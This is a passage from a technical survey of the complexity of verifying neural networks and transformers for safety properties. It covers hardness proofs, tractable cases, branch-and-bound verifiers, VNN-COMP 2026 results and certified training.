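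An input with an invalid digit goes to 1 and stays there, since $F(1) = 1$. After $n$ applications of this small function, the result is zero exactly when the input has $n$ valid digits followed by zeros. There are $2^n$ such inputs. For $n = 2$, they are 5/16, 7/16, 13/16 and 15/16.

ReLU networks can't reproduce the jumps of $F$ at 1/4 and 3/4, so Bournez and colleagues replace each jump with a steep slope that two neurons per layer can compute. The slopes also let a few invalid inputs reach zero, but each lies extremely close to a valid number with fewer than $n$ digits. The network fills the missing digits with 1s, so these inputs also represent an assignment of the variables.

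A fourth neuron carries the result of this test through the rest of the network, which adds it to the output at the end. The output is exactly zero for some input if the formula is satisfiable, and at least 1/2 for every input otherwise. A network of width 3 has no room for this extra neuron, so that case is still open for general inputs.

Verification is NP-hard even for width 4 and a single input, so it is para-NP-hard with width and input dimension together as the parameter. But the networks in the proof are very deep. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses, the network has to process 40,000 digits, and each takes several layers. If the depth is also small, the network has few neurons. Five hidden layers of four neurons each allow at most $2^{20}$ patterns of active and inactive neurons, or about a million, and linear programming can check each one.

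### Smooth activation functions

Exact verification is even harder for smooth activation functions such as tanh, because the decidability of the resulting equations depends on unproved conjectures. In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez and colleagues therefore allow a tolerance $\delta$. The verifier must answer yes if some input brings the output within $\delta$ of the target region, and no if every output stays more than $2\delta$ away. If the closest output is between these distances, either answer counts as correct.

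Their NP-completeness result for control loops of width 6 uses this tolerance. The result also holds for a network applied once, and it covers sigmoid and GELU as well as tanh. In the proof, a smooth network imitates a width-4 ReLU network in which each layer changes only one of the four numbers. Four smooth neurons copy the numbers, and two more approximate the ReLU function. A smooth neuron can copy a number almost exactly because a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. For example, $100 \tanh(x/100)$ is about 0.99997 when $x = 1$.

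### Low precision

Quantisation means storing a network's numbers in a few bits each. With four bits, one of them after the binary point, the available numbers are the multiples of 1/2 from −4 to 3.5. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic may not apply to a quantised network, because rounding can change the network's output. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that this mismatch can invalidate guarantees from existing verifiers.

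Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026), in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings*, prove that verification remains NP-complete for quantised networks with linear constraints on inputs and outputs. A violation is easy to confirm by running the network in its own arithmetic. To prove hardness, they translate 3-SAT into a network with one input per variable, which is 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes an OR gate like those in the hardness proof for deeper networks. A small group of neurons checks that each input is 0 or 1, and a final neuron adds up all the clauses. The network needs simple constants such as 1 and 1/2, and enough bits to count the clauses, about ten for 1,000 clauses.

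Combining the clause results two at a time, using $\max(0, a + b - 1)$ for results $a$ and $b$, avoids even this slow growth. No sum then exceeds 3, so the four-bit numbers described above are enough for a formula of any length. Verification is therefore para-NP-hard with precision as the parameter.

Some constraints refer to individual bits, for example "the last bit of the output must be 0". Thomas Henzinger and colleagues proved in 2021 that verification with such constraints can be PSPACE-hard, and many readers took this to mean that quantisation makes verification harder. Alsmann and colleagues trace the increase to a combination of two conditions:

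| How the network is given | Linear constraints | Constraints on individual bits |
|---|---|---|
| Already quantised | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact weights, with the bit width as a separate binary number | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard |

In the second row, the verifier might receive a network with the weight 1/3 and an instruction to run it with a million bits per number. The instruction is short, but an input that violates the constraint may be a million bits long. If any input violates a set of linear constraints, then some short input does too, but this isn't guaranteed for constraints on individual bits.

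A verifier still needs little memory when the numbers are fixed-point. It guesses the input one bit at a time, starting with the lowest, and for each neuron stores little more than a carry, as in addition by hand. Alsmann and colleagues use this to prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete for fixed-point arithmetic, and for floating-point arithmetic with a fixed number of exponent bits. If exponents can be any length, the verifier may have to align digits that are very far apart, and the best known upper bound is NEXP. Networks already stored in 8 or 16 bits belong in the first row of the table.

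### Narrow and low-precision networks

The width-4 hardness proof needs high numerical precision, whereas the four-bit proof needs more neurons as the Boolean formula grows. The width-4 proof uses about $2n$ bits to store $n$ Boolean values in one number. A 64-bit register holds only 32 of them, and a computer can try all $2^{32}$ assignments of 32 variables in a few seconds. The steep slopes need even more precision. For 100 variables and 400 clauses, the formula that Bournez and colleagues give for the width of these slopes requires about 481,000 bits.

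Neither proof applies to a network that has both narrow layers and low numerical precision. Such networks can be easy to check because each layer has few possible outputs. A layer of $w$ neurons with $p$ bits each has at most $2^{wp}$ possible outputs. A verifier can compute which of these the first layer can produce, run the second layer on each, and continue to the last layer. The table shows this maximum for one layer and how long it takes to go through that many outputs at a billion per second.

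| Neurons ($w$) | Bits per neuron ($p$) | Possible outputs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 65,536 | 0.07 milliseconds |
| 4 | 8 | $4.3 \times 10^9$ | 4.3 seconds |
| 4 | 16 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 585 years |
| 16 | 4 | $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ | 585 years |

If the network has only $w$ input values with $p$ bits each, this method has little advantage over running the network on every possible input, since there are at most $2^{wp}$ of them. A narrow layer helps more when there are many input values. For example, a network that reads images of 784 pixels with four bits each has about $10^{944}$ possible inputs, but if its first hidden layer has four neurons, the verifier only has to determine which combinations of four outputs that layer can produce.

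The verifier can find the first layer's possible outputs by adding the pixels one at a time. After each pixel, it keeps only the set of possible running totals for the four neurons, not the images that produced them. Alsmann and colleagues define arithmetic that rounds after every operation, so each running total also has four bits. There are at most 65,536 combinations of totals and 16 values for the next pixel, so the whole image takes at most about 820 million steps. The verifier then runs the rest of the network on each possible output of the first layer, so the later layers can have any width.

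Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) when parameterized by the width of the first hidden layer and the precision together. The argument assumes that each pixel can vary independently within its own range, that the hardware adds the pixels in a fixed order, and that no connection skips the first layer. This result follows directly from the definitions, and the closest published work concerns networks with one-bit numbers.

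Many chips store the running totals in more bits than they use for the inputs. The exact sum of 784 products of four-bit numbers can take 18 bits, and four such sums have up to $2^{72}$ combinations, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$. With $n$ inputs, width $w$ and a fixed precision, the number of combinations grows as $n^w$, so the method only shows that verification is in XP with the width as the parameter.

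### Binarized networks

In a binarized network, every weight and every neuron's output is 1 or −1. Each neuron outputs 1 if at least $R$ of its inputs match their weights. A verifier can again go through the inputs one at a time, keeping a count of matches for each neuron in the first layer. With 784 inputs and four neurons, there are up to $785^4$ combinations of counts, or about $3.8 \times 10^{11}$. If $R$ is at most 10, the verifier can stop counting at 10, and only $11^4 = 14{,}641$ combinations remain.

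*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) proves that a similar pattern holds for a different task, computing SHAP values. These measure how much each input contributes to a network's output, averaged over many ways of replacing the other inputs. For binarized networks, the computation takes polynomial time for any fixed width and is FPT in the width and $R$ together. It remains hard for networks of constant depth. Marzouk and colleagues also report that Jia and Rinard made verification more efficient by limiting $R$ during training.

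*On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (Shi, Shih and colleagues, 2020) converts binarized networks into decision diagrams, starting with single neurons that output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs reaches a threshold. In general, the diagram for a neuron with $n$ binary inputs can need on the order of $2^{n/2}$ nodes. If the weights and the threshold are whole numbers whose absolute values add up to $W$, about $nW$ nodes are enough, because the diagram only has to track a running total, as in the table for the knapsack problem.

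Shi and colleagues give the example of a neuron that outputs 1 if $1.15A + 0.95B - 1.05C \geq 0.52$. Multiplying by 100 gives whole numbers with $W = 367$. But the simpler rule $A + B - C \geq 1$ gives the same answer for all eight inputs, with $W$ of only 4. With whole-number weights, they could convert networks with hundreds of inputs, whereas earlier work had managed only dozens.

A computer has to combine the diagrams of a network's neurons to represent the whole network, and the result can be exponentially large. If it stays small, many questions become easy. For example, deciding whether someone has to flip at least $k$ inputs to change the network's decision is coNP-complete in general, but once the diagram is built, it takes time proportional to the diagram's size. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, build diagrams for blocks of a binarized network from the rule that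 each neuron counts matches. They use these diagrams to answer quantitative questions, such as how robust a network is over a whole region of inputs.

According to *QVIP* (2022), which presents a verifier based on integer linear programming, methods for verifying networks with one-bit numbers can hardly be extended to numbers with several bits because there are too many possibilities. A narrow layer of 16 one-bit neurons has at most 65,536 possible outputs, but with four bits per neuron it has up to $1.8 \times 10^{19}$.

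### Treewidth and training

A network can also be drawn as a graph, with a vertex for each neuron and an edge for each connection. *Tractability via Low Dimensionality* (Ganian, Sommer and Sorge, 2026) shows that the treewidth of this graph is at most twice the network's width and can be much smaller. If layers of 1,000 neurons alternate with layers of four, the width is 1,000 but the treewidth is at most 8.

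Small treewidth does not make verification tractable in exact arithmetic, because the hard networks of width 4 have a treewidth of at most 8. If both treewidth and precision are fixed, dynamic programming over a tree decomposition takes polynomial time. For each neuron in a bag, the verifier tries every possible output and records the sum of the inputs processed so far. When it removes the neuron from the bag, it checks that the sum produces the assumed output. The number of possible sums can grow with the number of connections, so this is an XP result unless each neuron has few inputs.

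Ganian and colleagues use treewidth for a different problem, training a quantised network. Given a network without weights, a list of examples and a number $\ell$, the task is to decide whether some choice of weights reproduces all but $\ell$ of the examples. They prove that for any fixed precision, training is FPT if the parameter combines the treewidth, the number of inputs, and either the number of outputs or $\ell$.

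These results add little for verification. A network with $\alpha$ inputs, each with $d$ possible values, has only $d^\alpha$ input combinations. When $d$ is fixed and $\alpha$ is small, a verifier can run the network on all of them, whatever its treewidth.

Training is harder than verification because a single choice of weights has to work for many examples at once. For $d = 16$ and two inputs, there can be 256 different examples, so an algorithm that records a neuron's output on each of them has to distinguish up to $16^{256}$ records, or about $10^{308}$. A verifier considers one input at a time, so it only has to distinguish 16 outputs. Training is easier in another respect, because the algorithm can choose the weights. Ganian and colleagues prove that if suitable weights exist, some suitable weights give each neuron a limited number of nonzero connections, which keeps the sums in their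 dynamic program small. A verifier has to work with the weights it is given, so it can't rely on this limit.

Training can be NP-hard even for networks that are trivial to verify. Ganian and colleagues prove this for a single output neuron with no hidden layer, where every number is 0 or 1. Their proof reduces the problem of choosing sets that together contain every item exactly once to training this network. Each set becomes an input, and a weight of 1 means that the set is chosen. For each item, one training example rules out choosing two sets that contain it, and another rules out choosing none of them. But once the weights are known, the neuron's largest output is easy to find by setting every input with weight 1 to 1 and the rest to 0.

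## The number of undecided neurons

A large network can be easy to verify if most of its neurons are either always active or always inactive on the permitted inputs. An always-active neuron passes on its weighted sum unchanged, and an always-inactive neuron outputs zero, so a verifier has to consider separate cases only for the remaining neurons. Existing tools verify some networks with millions of parameters, either because few neurons remain undecided or because good bounds make it unnecessary to check most of the cases.

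### Interval bounds

The cheapest way to settle neurons is to calculate a range for each one. A verifier starts from the ranges of the inputs, works out the lowest and highest possible weighted sum of each neuron in the first layer, and uses the resulting output ranges for the next layer. Suppose a network has two inputs between 0 and 1, and its output is the sum of four hidden neurons:

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Range | Status |
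|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ | 1 to 3 | Always active |
| B | $x_1 + x_2 - 3$ | −3 to −1 | Always inactive |
| C | $x_1 - x_2$ | −1 to 1 | Undecided |
| D | $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ | −1 to 1 | Undecided |

The verifier can replace A with the formula $x_1 + x_2 + 1$ and delete B. C and D are undecided (also called unstable) because their ranges include both negative and positive numbers. This leaves four cases instead of 16, each with one linear program.

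With $u$ undecided neurons, solving at most $2^u$ linear programs settles each inequality in the constraint. Verification is therefore fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in $u$, whereas the exponent in the total number of linear regions grows with the number of inputs and layers. At a million programs per second, solving all $2^u$ takes about a second for $u = 20$ and more than 36,000 years for $u = 60$.

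The number $u$ depends on the permitted inputs as well as on the network. If $x_1$ lies between 0.8 and 1 and $x_2$ between 0 and 0.2, C is always active and only D is undecided. The number also depends on how tight the bounds are. Interval bounds treat the inputs of each neuron as independent, so the ranges tend to become too wide in deeper layers. *Expediting Neural Network Verification via Network Reduction* (2023) points out that deciding exactly whether a neuron is settled is as hard as verification itself. Tools therefore use bounds that are quick to compute and treat every neuron those bounds don't settle as undecided.

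### Branch and bound

Suppose the output of the four-neuron network must not exceed 4.2. Its true maximum is 4, but adding the neurons' highest values gives an upper bound of $3 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 5$, which is too high to prove that the constraint holds.

A linear relaxation gives a better bound. For a weighted sum $z$ between −1 and 1, $\max(0, z)$ never exceeds $(z + 1)/2$, the line joining the ends of its graph. The sum of C and D is therefore at most $x_1 + \tfrac12$. Adding A gives $2x_1 + x_2 + \tfrac32$, which is at most 4.5, still above 4.2.

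An incomplete verifier stops here and answers "unknown". A complete verifier continues until it has either a proof or a violation, if it has enough time. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound, which splits the problem at an undecided neuron and calculates new bounds for each half. Here it could split at C:

1. If C is inactive, the output is A plus D, which is at most $\tfrac32(x_1 + x_2) + 1 \leq 4$.
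2. If C is active, the output is $2x_1 + 1$ plus D, which is at most $2x_1 + 1 + \tfrac12(x_1 + x_2) \leq 4$.

Both bounds are below 4.2, so the constraint holds and the verifier never has to split at D. With interval bounds alone, the second case would need another split, for three cases in total. If the limit were 4.6, the linear relaxation would prove the constraint without any split.

The number of cases can double with each level of splitting, so bounds that finish every branch five levels earlier can reduce the work by a factor of 32. A verifier can also split the input ranges if the network has few inputs. The number of input pieces grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) splits neurons instead.

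Better bounds take longer to calculate, and a verifier may need them for thousands of subproblems. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) reduces this time by using the condition that each split adds. For example, if a split adds the condition $2x_1 + x_2 \leq 1$ and $x_2$ cannot be negative, then $x_1$ can be at most 0.5, and the smaller range may settle more neurons. The method reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96 per cent, equivalent to removing four or five levels from a full tree.

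Zhou and colleagues also give timings for a network with 800 to 1,600 undecided neurons. Recalculating every bound from scratch can take 10 seconds per subproblem, while their faster update takes 0.3 seconds. No computer could go through $2^{800}$ cases, so a verifier can succeed on such a network only if its bounds let it stop early on nearly all branches. A small $u$ is enough to make verification feasible, but it may not be necessary.

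### The verification competition

Researchers have compared their tools every year since 2020 in the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools on cloud computers of equal cost. An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxations with branch and bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 instances in the main track, or 94 per cent. These are some of its results:

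| Networks | Size | Time limit per instance | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 parameters | 116 seconds | 186 of 186 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 parameters | 20 seconds | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million parameters | 20 minutes on average | 18 of 18 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters | 100 seconds | 160 of 200 |
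| Binarized traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million parameters | 480 seconds | 36 of 45 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | 100 seconds | 123 of 200 |
| Image classifiers trained for verifiability | 7 layers | 6 minutes on average | 38 of 60 |

The usual property for the image classifiers is local robustness, which means that no permitted change to a given image alters the network's classification. Each image needs its own proof, which covers only that image and a small neighbourhood around it. The ACAS Xu properties cover larger regions, but these networks have only five inputs and 300 neurons.

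Small networks account for much of the 94 per cent. Nearly a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have one hidden layer of 128 neurons. Without those instances, the share is 91 per cent. However, the CIFAR-100 benchmark excludes images that simple bounds can verify, so its instances are harder than a random sample.

The baseline tool SuperSimple searches for violations, tries linear relaxations, and then stops without branching. It solved 1,551 instances, finding 85 per cent as many violations as α,β-CROWN but only 27 per cent as many proofs of safety. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor, but it suggests that branching matters mainly for proving that no violation exists.

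Another benchmark rewrites networks to compute the same function with more undecided neurons, which directly tests the effect of those neurons. For example, if a neuron's output $z$ always lies between 1 and 3, it equals $\max(0, z - 2) - \max(0, 2 - z) + 2$, so two undecided neurons can replace one settled neuron. The benchmark has 120 instances, which include both original and rewritten networks. α,β-CROWN solved all of them, while SuperSimple solved 52.

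Network size is a poor predictor of where the tools fail. The tools had more trouble with vision transformers of about 70,000 parameters than with VGG-16, which is roughly 2,000 times as large. Transformers contain several kinds of nonlinear operation besides ReLU. Some of the VGG-16 properties allow changes to only one pixel, which probably leaves relatively few neurons undecided. For the traffic-sign classifiers, the tools found violations but proved no instance safe.

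The tools also make mistakes. α,β-CROWN gave one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94 such answers. A wrong claim of safety can go unnoticed, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer and penalise such a claim only if some tool finds a violation. ACT reported proving all 200 vision-transformer properties, and the results don't show whether it was right about those that α,β-CROWN could not solve.

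Certificates would settle such disagreements. *TorchLean* (2026) describes one format, in which each final case of a branch-and-bound search comes with bounds that a small Lean program can recheck. Ladner and colleagues list requiring proofs of safety as a long-term goal of the competition.

All these networks are far smaller than frontier models. Kimi K2, a language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. But the tools are improving quickly. A Stony Brook University team built Vibecheck, which came second with 3,108 solved instances, in two months, with Anthropic's Claude as the programmer.

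### Training networks for verification

Designers can also train networks to have fewer undecided neurons. In 2018, Kai Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for such neurons to the training objective, which made verification faster. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) presents a newer version that pushes the slope of the upper line in the linear relaxation towards 0 or 1, the values for settled neurons. For C and D above, the slope is 1/2. If the weighted sum ranged from −0.1 to 0.9, the slope would be 0.9. The largest network in the paper's experiments has 17 million parameters.

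Most current methods instead train on interval bounds. For each training image, they calculate a range for each output that covers all permitted changes to the image, then adjust the weights to reduce the worst error these ranges allow. This overestimates the true worst-case error, while a quick search for a harmful change underestimates it. MTL-IBP, one of the leading methods, minimises a weighted average of these two estimates (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*). Such training also tends to reduce $u$, because a narrower range is less likely to include both negative and positive numbers.

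According to *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), researchers prefer interval bounds for training because they are easier to optimise than tighter bounds, and leave the tighter bounds to the complete verifier that checks the finished network.

Ladner and colleagues give results for six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP. CIFAR-10 contains small photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains photographs in 200. A permitted change of 2/255 means each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may shift by up to 2. The time limit for α,β-CROWN was 1,000 seconds per image, with 10,000 test images per network.

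| Images and permitted change | Network | Correct on unchanged images | Correct and proved robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
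| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

Good networks with ordinary training classify about 95 per cent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Making a network verifiable therefore lowers accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points for the smaller permitted change and nearly 40 for the larger one, although the comparison isn't exact because the architectures differ. Whether a designer can accept such a loss depends on what the rest of the system does with the network's output.

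The wide network in the second row is more accurate than the standard one, but the verifier proved it robust on fewer images. It may still be the more robust of the two, because some checks timed out. If both networks are robust on every image that timed out, the wide network is robust on 74.6 per cent of images and the standard network on 72.6 per cent. Across all six networks, 2,994 of 60,000 checks (5 per cent) timed out.

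Kaulen and colleagues compared training methods over the whole trade-off between accuracy and proved robustness, whereas earlier papers had each reported a single setting. They found better settings for most methods, including old ones, so recent progress was smaller than those papers had suggested, especially for larger permitted changes.

### Worst cases and trained networks

The hardness proofs in earlier sections use networks that encode formulas or graphs. Nobody trains such networks for a practical task, so the proofs may be a poor guide to the networks people use. Even networks that encode formulas are not always hard to verify. VNN-COMP 2026 included 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables. These networks have up to 700 hidden neurons, yet four tools solved all of them.

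One possible explanation is that a network is hard to verify only if its weights have exact values that training would never produce. If so, adding a little random noise to the weights should make verification easy. The simplex method for linear programming behaves similarly. It can take exponential time on contrived inputs, but Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proved in 2004 that it takes polynomial time on average once the numbers in those inputs contain slight random noise. Their approach, called smoothed analysis, lets an adversary choose the input and then averages the running time over the noise.

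Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, considers an adversary who chooses a network whose weights and constants lie between −1 and 1. Each weight and constant then receives independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of $2^{-11}$, or about 0.0005. The paper proves that no exact verifier has polynomial expected running time for every network the adversary could choose, unless NP is contained in BPP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms solve in polynomial time with a small probability of error. Few complexity theorists expect NP to be contained in BPP. The result holds even for networks with one hidden layer in which each neuron has at most three inputs.

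The proof translates a 3-SAT formula with $m$ clauses into a network with four neurons per clause. Let $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_3$ be the values of the clause's three terms, where a term is either a variable $x$ or its negation $1 - x$. The clause adds

$$\tfrac23 \sum_{j=1}^{3} \max\big(0, \ell_j - \tfrac12\big) - \max\Big(0, \tfrac{\ell_1 + \ell_2 + \ell_3 - 1}{3}\Big)$$

to the output. If $k$ of the terms are 1 and the rest are 0, the first part equals $k/3$. The second part equals $(k-1)/3$ when $k$ is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. A true clause therefore adds 1/3 and a false clause adds nothing. Inputs between 0 and 1 give no advantage, because rounding each one to the nearer end never lowers the output. The network's largest output is thus one third of the largest number of clauses that can be true together.

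Noise could still change the answer. If the best assignment for a formula with 1,000 clauses leaves one clause false, the largest output is 333 instead of 333⅓, and noise in about 14,000 weights and constants could hide the difference. Soltanalian therefore needs formulas with a large gap between the two possible answers. Such formulas come from Johan Håstad's 2001 work, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas that some assignment satisfies completely from formulas in which every assignment leaves at least a tenth of the clauses false.

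For 1,000 clauses, the largest output is then either 333⅓ or at most 300. A limit halfway between them leaves a margin of 16.7 on each side. By Soltanalian's bound, noise changes the output by at most about 9 on average. The margin and this bound both grow in proportion to $m$, so the same noise level works for formulas of any length. The probability that noise changes the answer is at most $e^{-m/8}$, which is below $10^{-54}$ for 1,000 clauses. A fast verifier for noisy networks would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for an NP-hard problem.

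The answer can stay the same under much more noise than the proof allows. In Soltanalian's experiments, noise with a standard deviation of 0.042 left the answer unchanged about 70 per cent of the time for networks with eight clauses and 99 per cent for networks with 1,024. At 0.063, adding clauses no longer made the answer reliable, because the noise shifted the largest output consistently in one direction.

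The theorem rules out one explanation for the success of verifiers, but it doesn't show that trained networks are hard to verify. An adversary chooses the original networks, and noise of this size leaves their structure intact. Training might produce a different structure, such as one with large safety margins. Soltanalian notes that the theorem also doesn't rule out fast algorithms when the number of undecided neurons is bounded. In the construction, all $4m$ neurons that encode the formula are undecided, so the theorem is consistent with verification being FPT in $u$. No comparable theorem covers trained networks, and the evidence about them is still mainly running times, including the 5 per cent of checks that timed out on networks trained to be easy to verify.

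## Context length in transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The networks in earlier sections have a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer accepts sequences of any length up to its context length. Its layers contain attention heads. For each position in the text, a head scores the positions available to it, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values at those positions. The weights usually come from softmax, which makes each weight proportional to $e^s$ for a score $s$. The model generates a response one token at a time, appending each token to the text before running again.

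The verification question is whether some token sequence makes the transformer produce a forbidden output. Theorists usually study transformers that accept or reject sequences, and ask whether a given transformer accepts at least one. If accepting stands for producing the forbidden output, any accepted sequence violates the safety constraint.

### Texts of any length

If texts can be arbitrarily long, no algorithm can determine for every transformer whether it accepts at least one text. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves this for encoders, which process the whole text and don't feed their output back. The encoders in the proof receive the exact number of each position and use hardmax attention, which splits all its weight equally among the positions with the highest score.

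The proof uses a tiling problem that is known to be undecidable. The task is to fill a triangle of any size with tiles, given rules about which tiles may be neighbours and which must come first and last. The text lists the tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second, and so on. A tile in row $i$ therefore has its neighbour in the next row $i$ positions later. An attention head can find that position, so a transformer with four layers can check all the rules and accept only correct tilings. The question stays undecidable even if the number of bits per value grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

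Two later papers proved undecidability for transformers with only two layers. In *The Counting Power of Transformers*, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues (2025) proved it for softmax transformers that have no information about token order. In *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026) proved it for transformers with fixed precision everywhere except inside attention, where precision grows with the logarithm of the input length.

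Both proofs rely on counting. A head that weights all positions equally computes the share of each letter in the text, so a transformer can compare how often letters occur. Yang and colleagues encode $2 \times 3 = 6$ as the text xx zzyZZY zzyZZY zzyZZY, without the spaces. It contains two x's, three y's and six z's. To check the multiplication, the transformer mainly tests that at every y, the z's outnumber the Z's by the number of x's, and that at every Y, the two are equal. By combining such pieces, a transformer can accept exactly the texts that encode a whole-number solution of a given polynomial equation. Yuri Matiyasevich proved in 1970 that no algorithm can decide whether such an equation has a solution.

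The question therefore remains undecidable even when a transformer is limited to two layers. It is decidable for the one-layer transformers that Yang and colleagues study, because Chen, Ma and Li showed in 2025 how to compute a length beyond which no text needs checking.

### Fixed precision

On real hardware, every number has a fixed number of bits. For the transformer encoders that Sälzer and colleagues study, this makes it decidable whether any input causes a violation. A very long text must contain stretches that can be cut without changing the encoder's output, so if a violation exists, there is also one of limited length.

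The shortest violation can still be very long. Yang and colleagues point out that a one-layer transformer with $p$-bit numbers can accept exactly the texts with at least $2^p$ copies of the letter a. If accepting a text counts as a violation, the shortest violation with 16-bit numbers has 65,536 tokens.

Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study heads that each read only one position, the one with the highest score. When several earlier positions tie, the head takes either the latest or the earliest. The choice affects the complexity:

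| Attention | Shortest violation | Deciding whether there is a violation | Proved by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One position, latest match | Up to doubly exponential | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| One position, earliest match | At most exponential | In NEXP | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax or hardmax, fixed precision, periodic position codes | At most exponential | In NEXP | Sälzer and colleagues |

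EXPSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory exponential in the input size, and it contains NEXP. If the encoders in the last row may use arbitrary position codes, the problem is also NEXP-hard.

In the proof for the first row of the table, the text describes a grid with $2^n$ columns. Each cell consists of its column number in $n$ bits and a symbol. A head can find the most recent earlier cell with the same column number, which is in the previous row, and compare the two symbols. The transformer can therefore check that each row follows from the previous one by one step of a Turing machine with $2^n$ tape cells. If the machine uses its tape to count in binary from all zeros to all ones, the text needs at least $2^{2^n}$ rows. For $n = 6$ that is more than $10^{19}$ rows, although the transformer's size is only polynomial in $n$. The construction fails if the head takes the earliest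 match, because it then finds the cell in the first row instead of the previous one.

Softmax transformers may be easier to verify than the first row of the table suggests. Yang and colleagues prove that if a softmax transformer also rounds to a fixed number of bits inside attention, the length of its shortest violation is at most exponential in the precision, the number of layers and the dimension of the vectors it stores at each position.

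### Prompts of bounded length

A deployed model has a maximum context length, so an engineer only has to consider finitely many prompts. Sälzer and colleagues show that finding a violation of at most $n$ tokens is NP-complete if the input gives $n$ in unary, and NEXP-complete if it gives $n$ in binary. As with a control loop that applies the same network repeatedly, the unary case is the relevant one whenever it is practical to run the model on a full-length text.

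With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{10} \approx 9.8 \times 10^{46}$ possible ten-token prompts. A data centre that ran a million prompts per second would take 42 minutes to run every two-token prompt, four years to run every three-token prompt and $3 \times 10^{33}$ years to run every ten-token prompt.

For a fixed vocabulary, verification is fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) in the context length $L$, but with 50,000 possible tokens the running time includes a factor of $50{,}000^L$, which is impractical beyond two or three tokens. If the vocabulary can grow with the problem, exhaustive search only places verification in XP, and verification is probably not FPT, because a small transformer can recognise cliques. Suppose each person in a friendship network is a token and prompts have at most $k$ tokens. An attention head that weights all positions equally can detect which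 people the prompt names. A ReLU network then adds up $\max(0, t_u + t_v - 1)$ over all pairs of friends $u$ and $v$, where $t_u$ is 1 if the prompt names $u$ and 0 otherwise. The sum reaches $k(k-1)/2$ exactly when the prompt names $k$ people who are all friends with each other. If the transformer produces the forbidden output exactly when the sum reaches this value, finding a violation solves CLIQUE. Verification is therefore W[1]-hard in the context length, even with one attention layer.

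*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether some polynomial-length prompt makes a transformer perform a task to a given accuracy, even if the task consists of a single input and its desired output.

*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (Feng and Stiller, 2026) examines whether any permitted prompt makes a model reveal a secret. If the model chooses its tokens deterministically, certifying that no prompt does so is coNP-complete. If it chooses them at random, the constraint might instead limit the probability of a leak to, say, 1 per cent. To check even one prompt, a verifier may then have to count how many of the exponentially many possible sequences of random choices lead to a leak. Certification becomes complete for coNP<sup>PP</sup>, a class that combines this kind of counting with the search over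 all prompts. The counting is unnecessary if the model makes only one random choice, at the end, from a short table of probabilities.

### When tokens contribute separately

Feng and Stiller also found a tractable case. Suppose a single attention head reads the whole prompt from a fixed position, and the forbidden output occurs when the head's average exceeds 0.5. If the token at position $i$ has weight $b_i$ before normalisation and value $v_i$, the condition is

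$$\frac{\sum_i b_i v_i}{\sum_i b_i} > 0.5, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \sum_i b_i (v_i - 0.5) > 0.$$

Each position now contributes its own term, so the verifier can choose the worst token at each position separately. For 1,000 positions and 50,000 tokens, it evaluates 50 million terms instead of $50{,}000^{1000}$ prompts.

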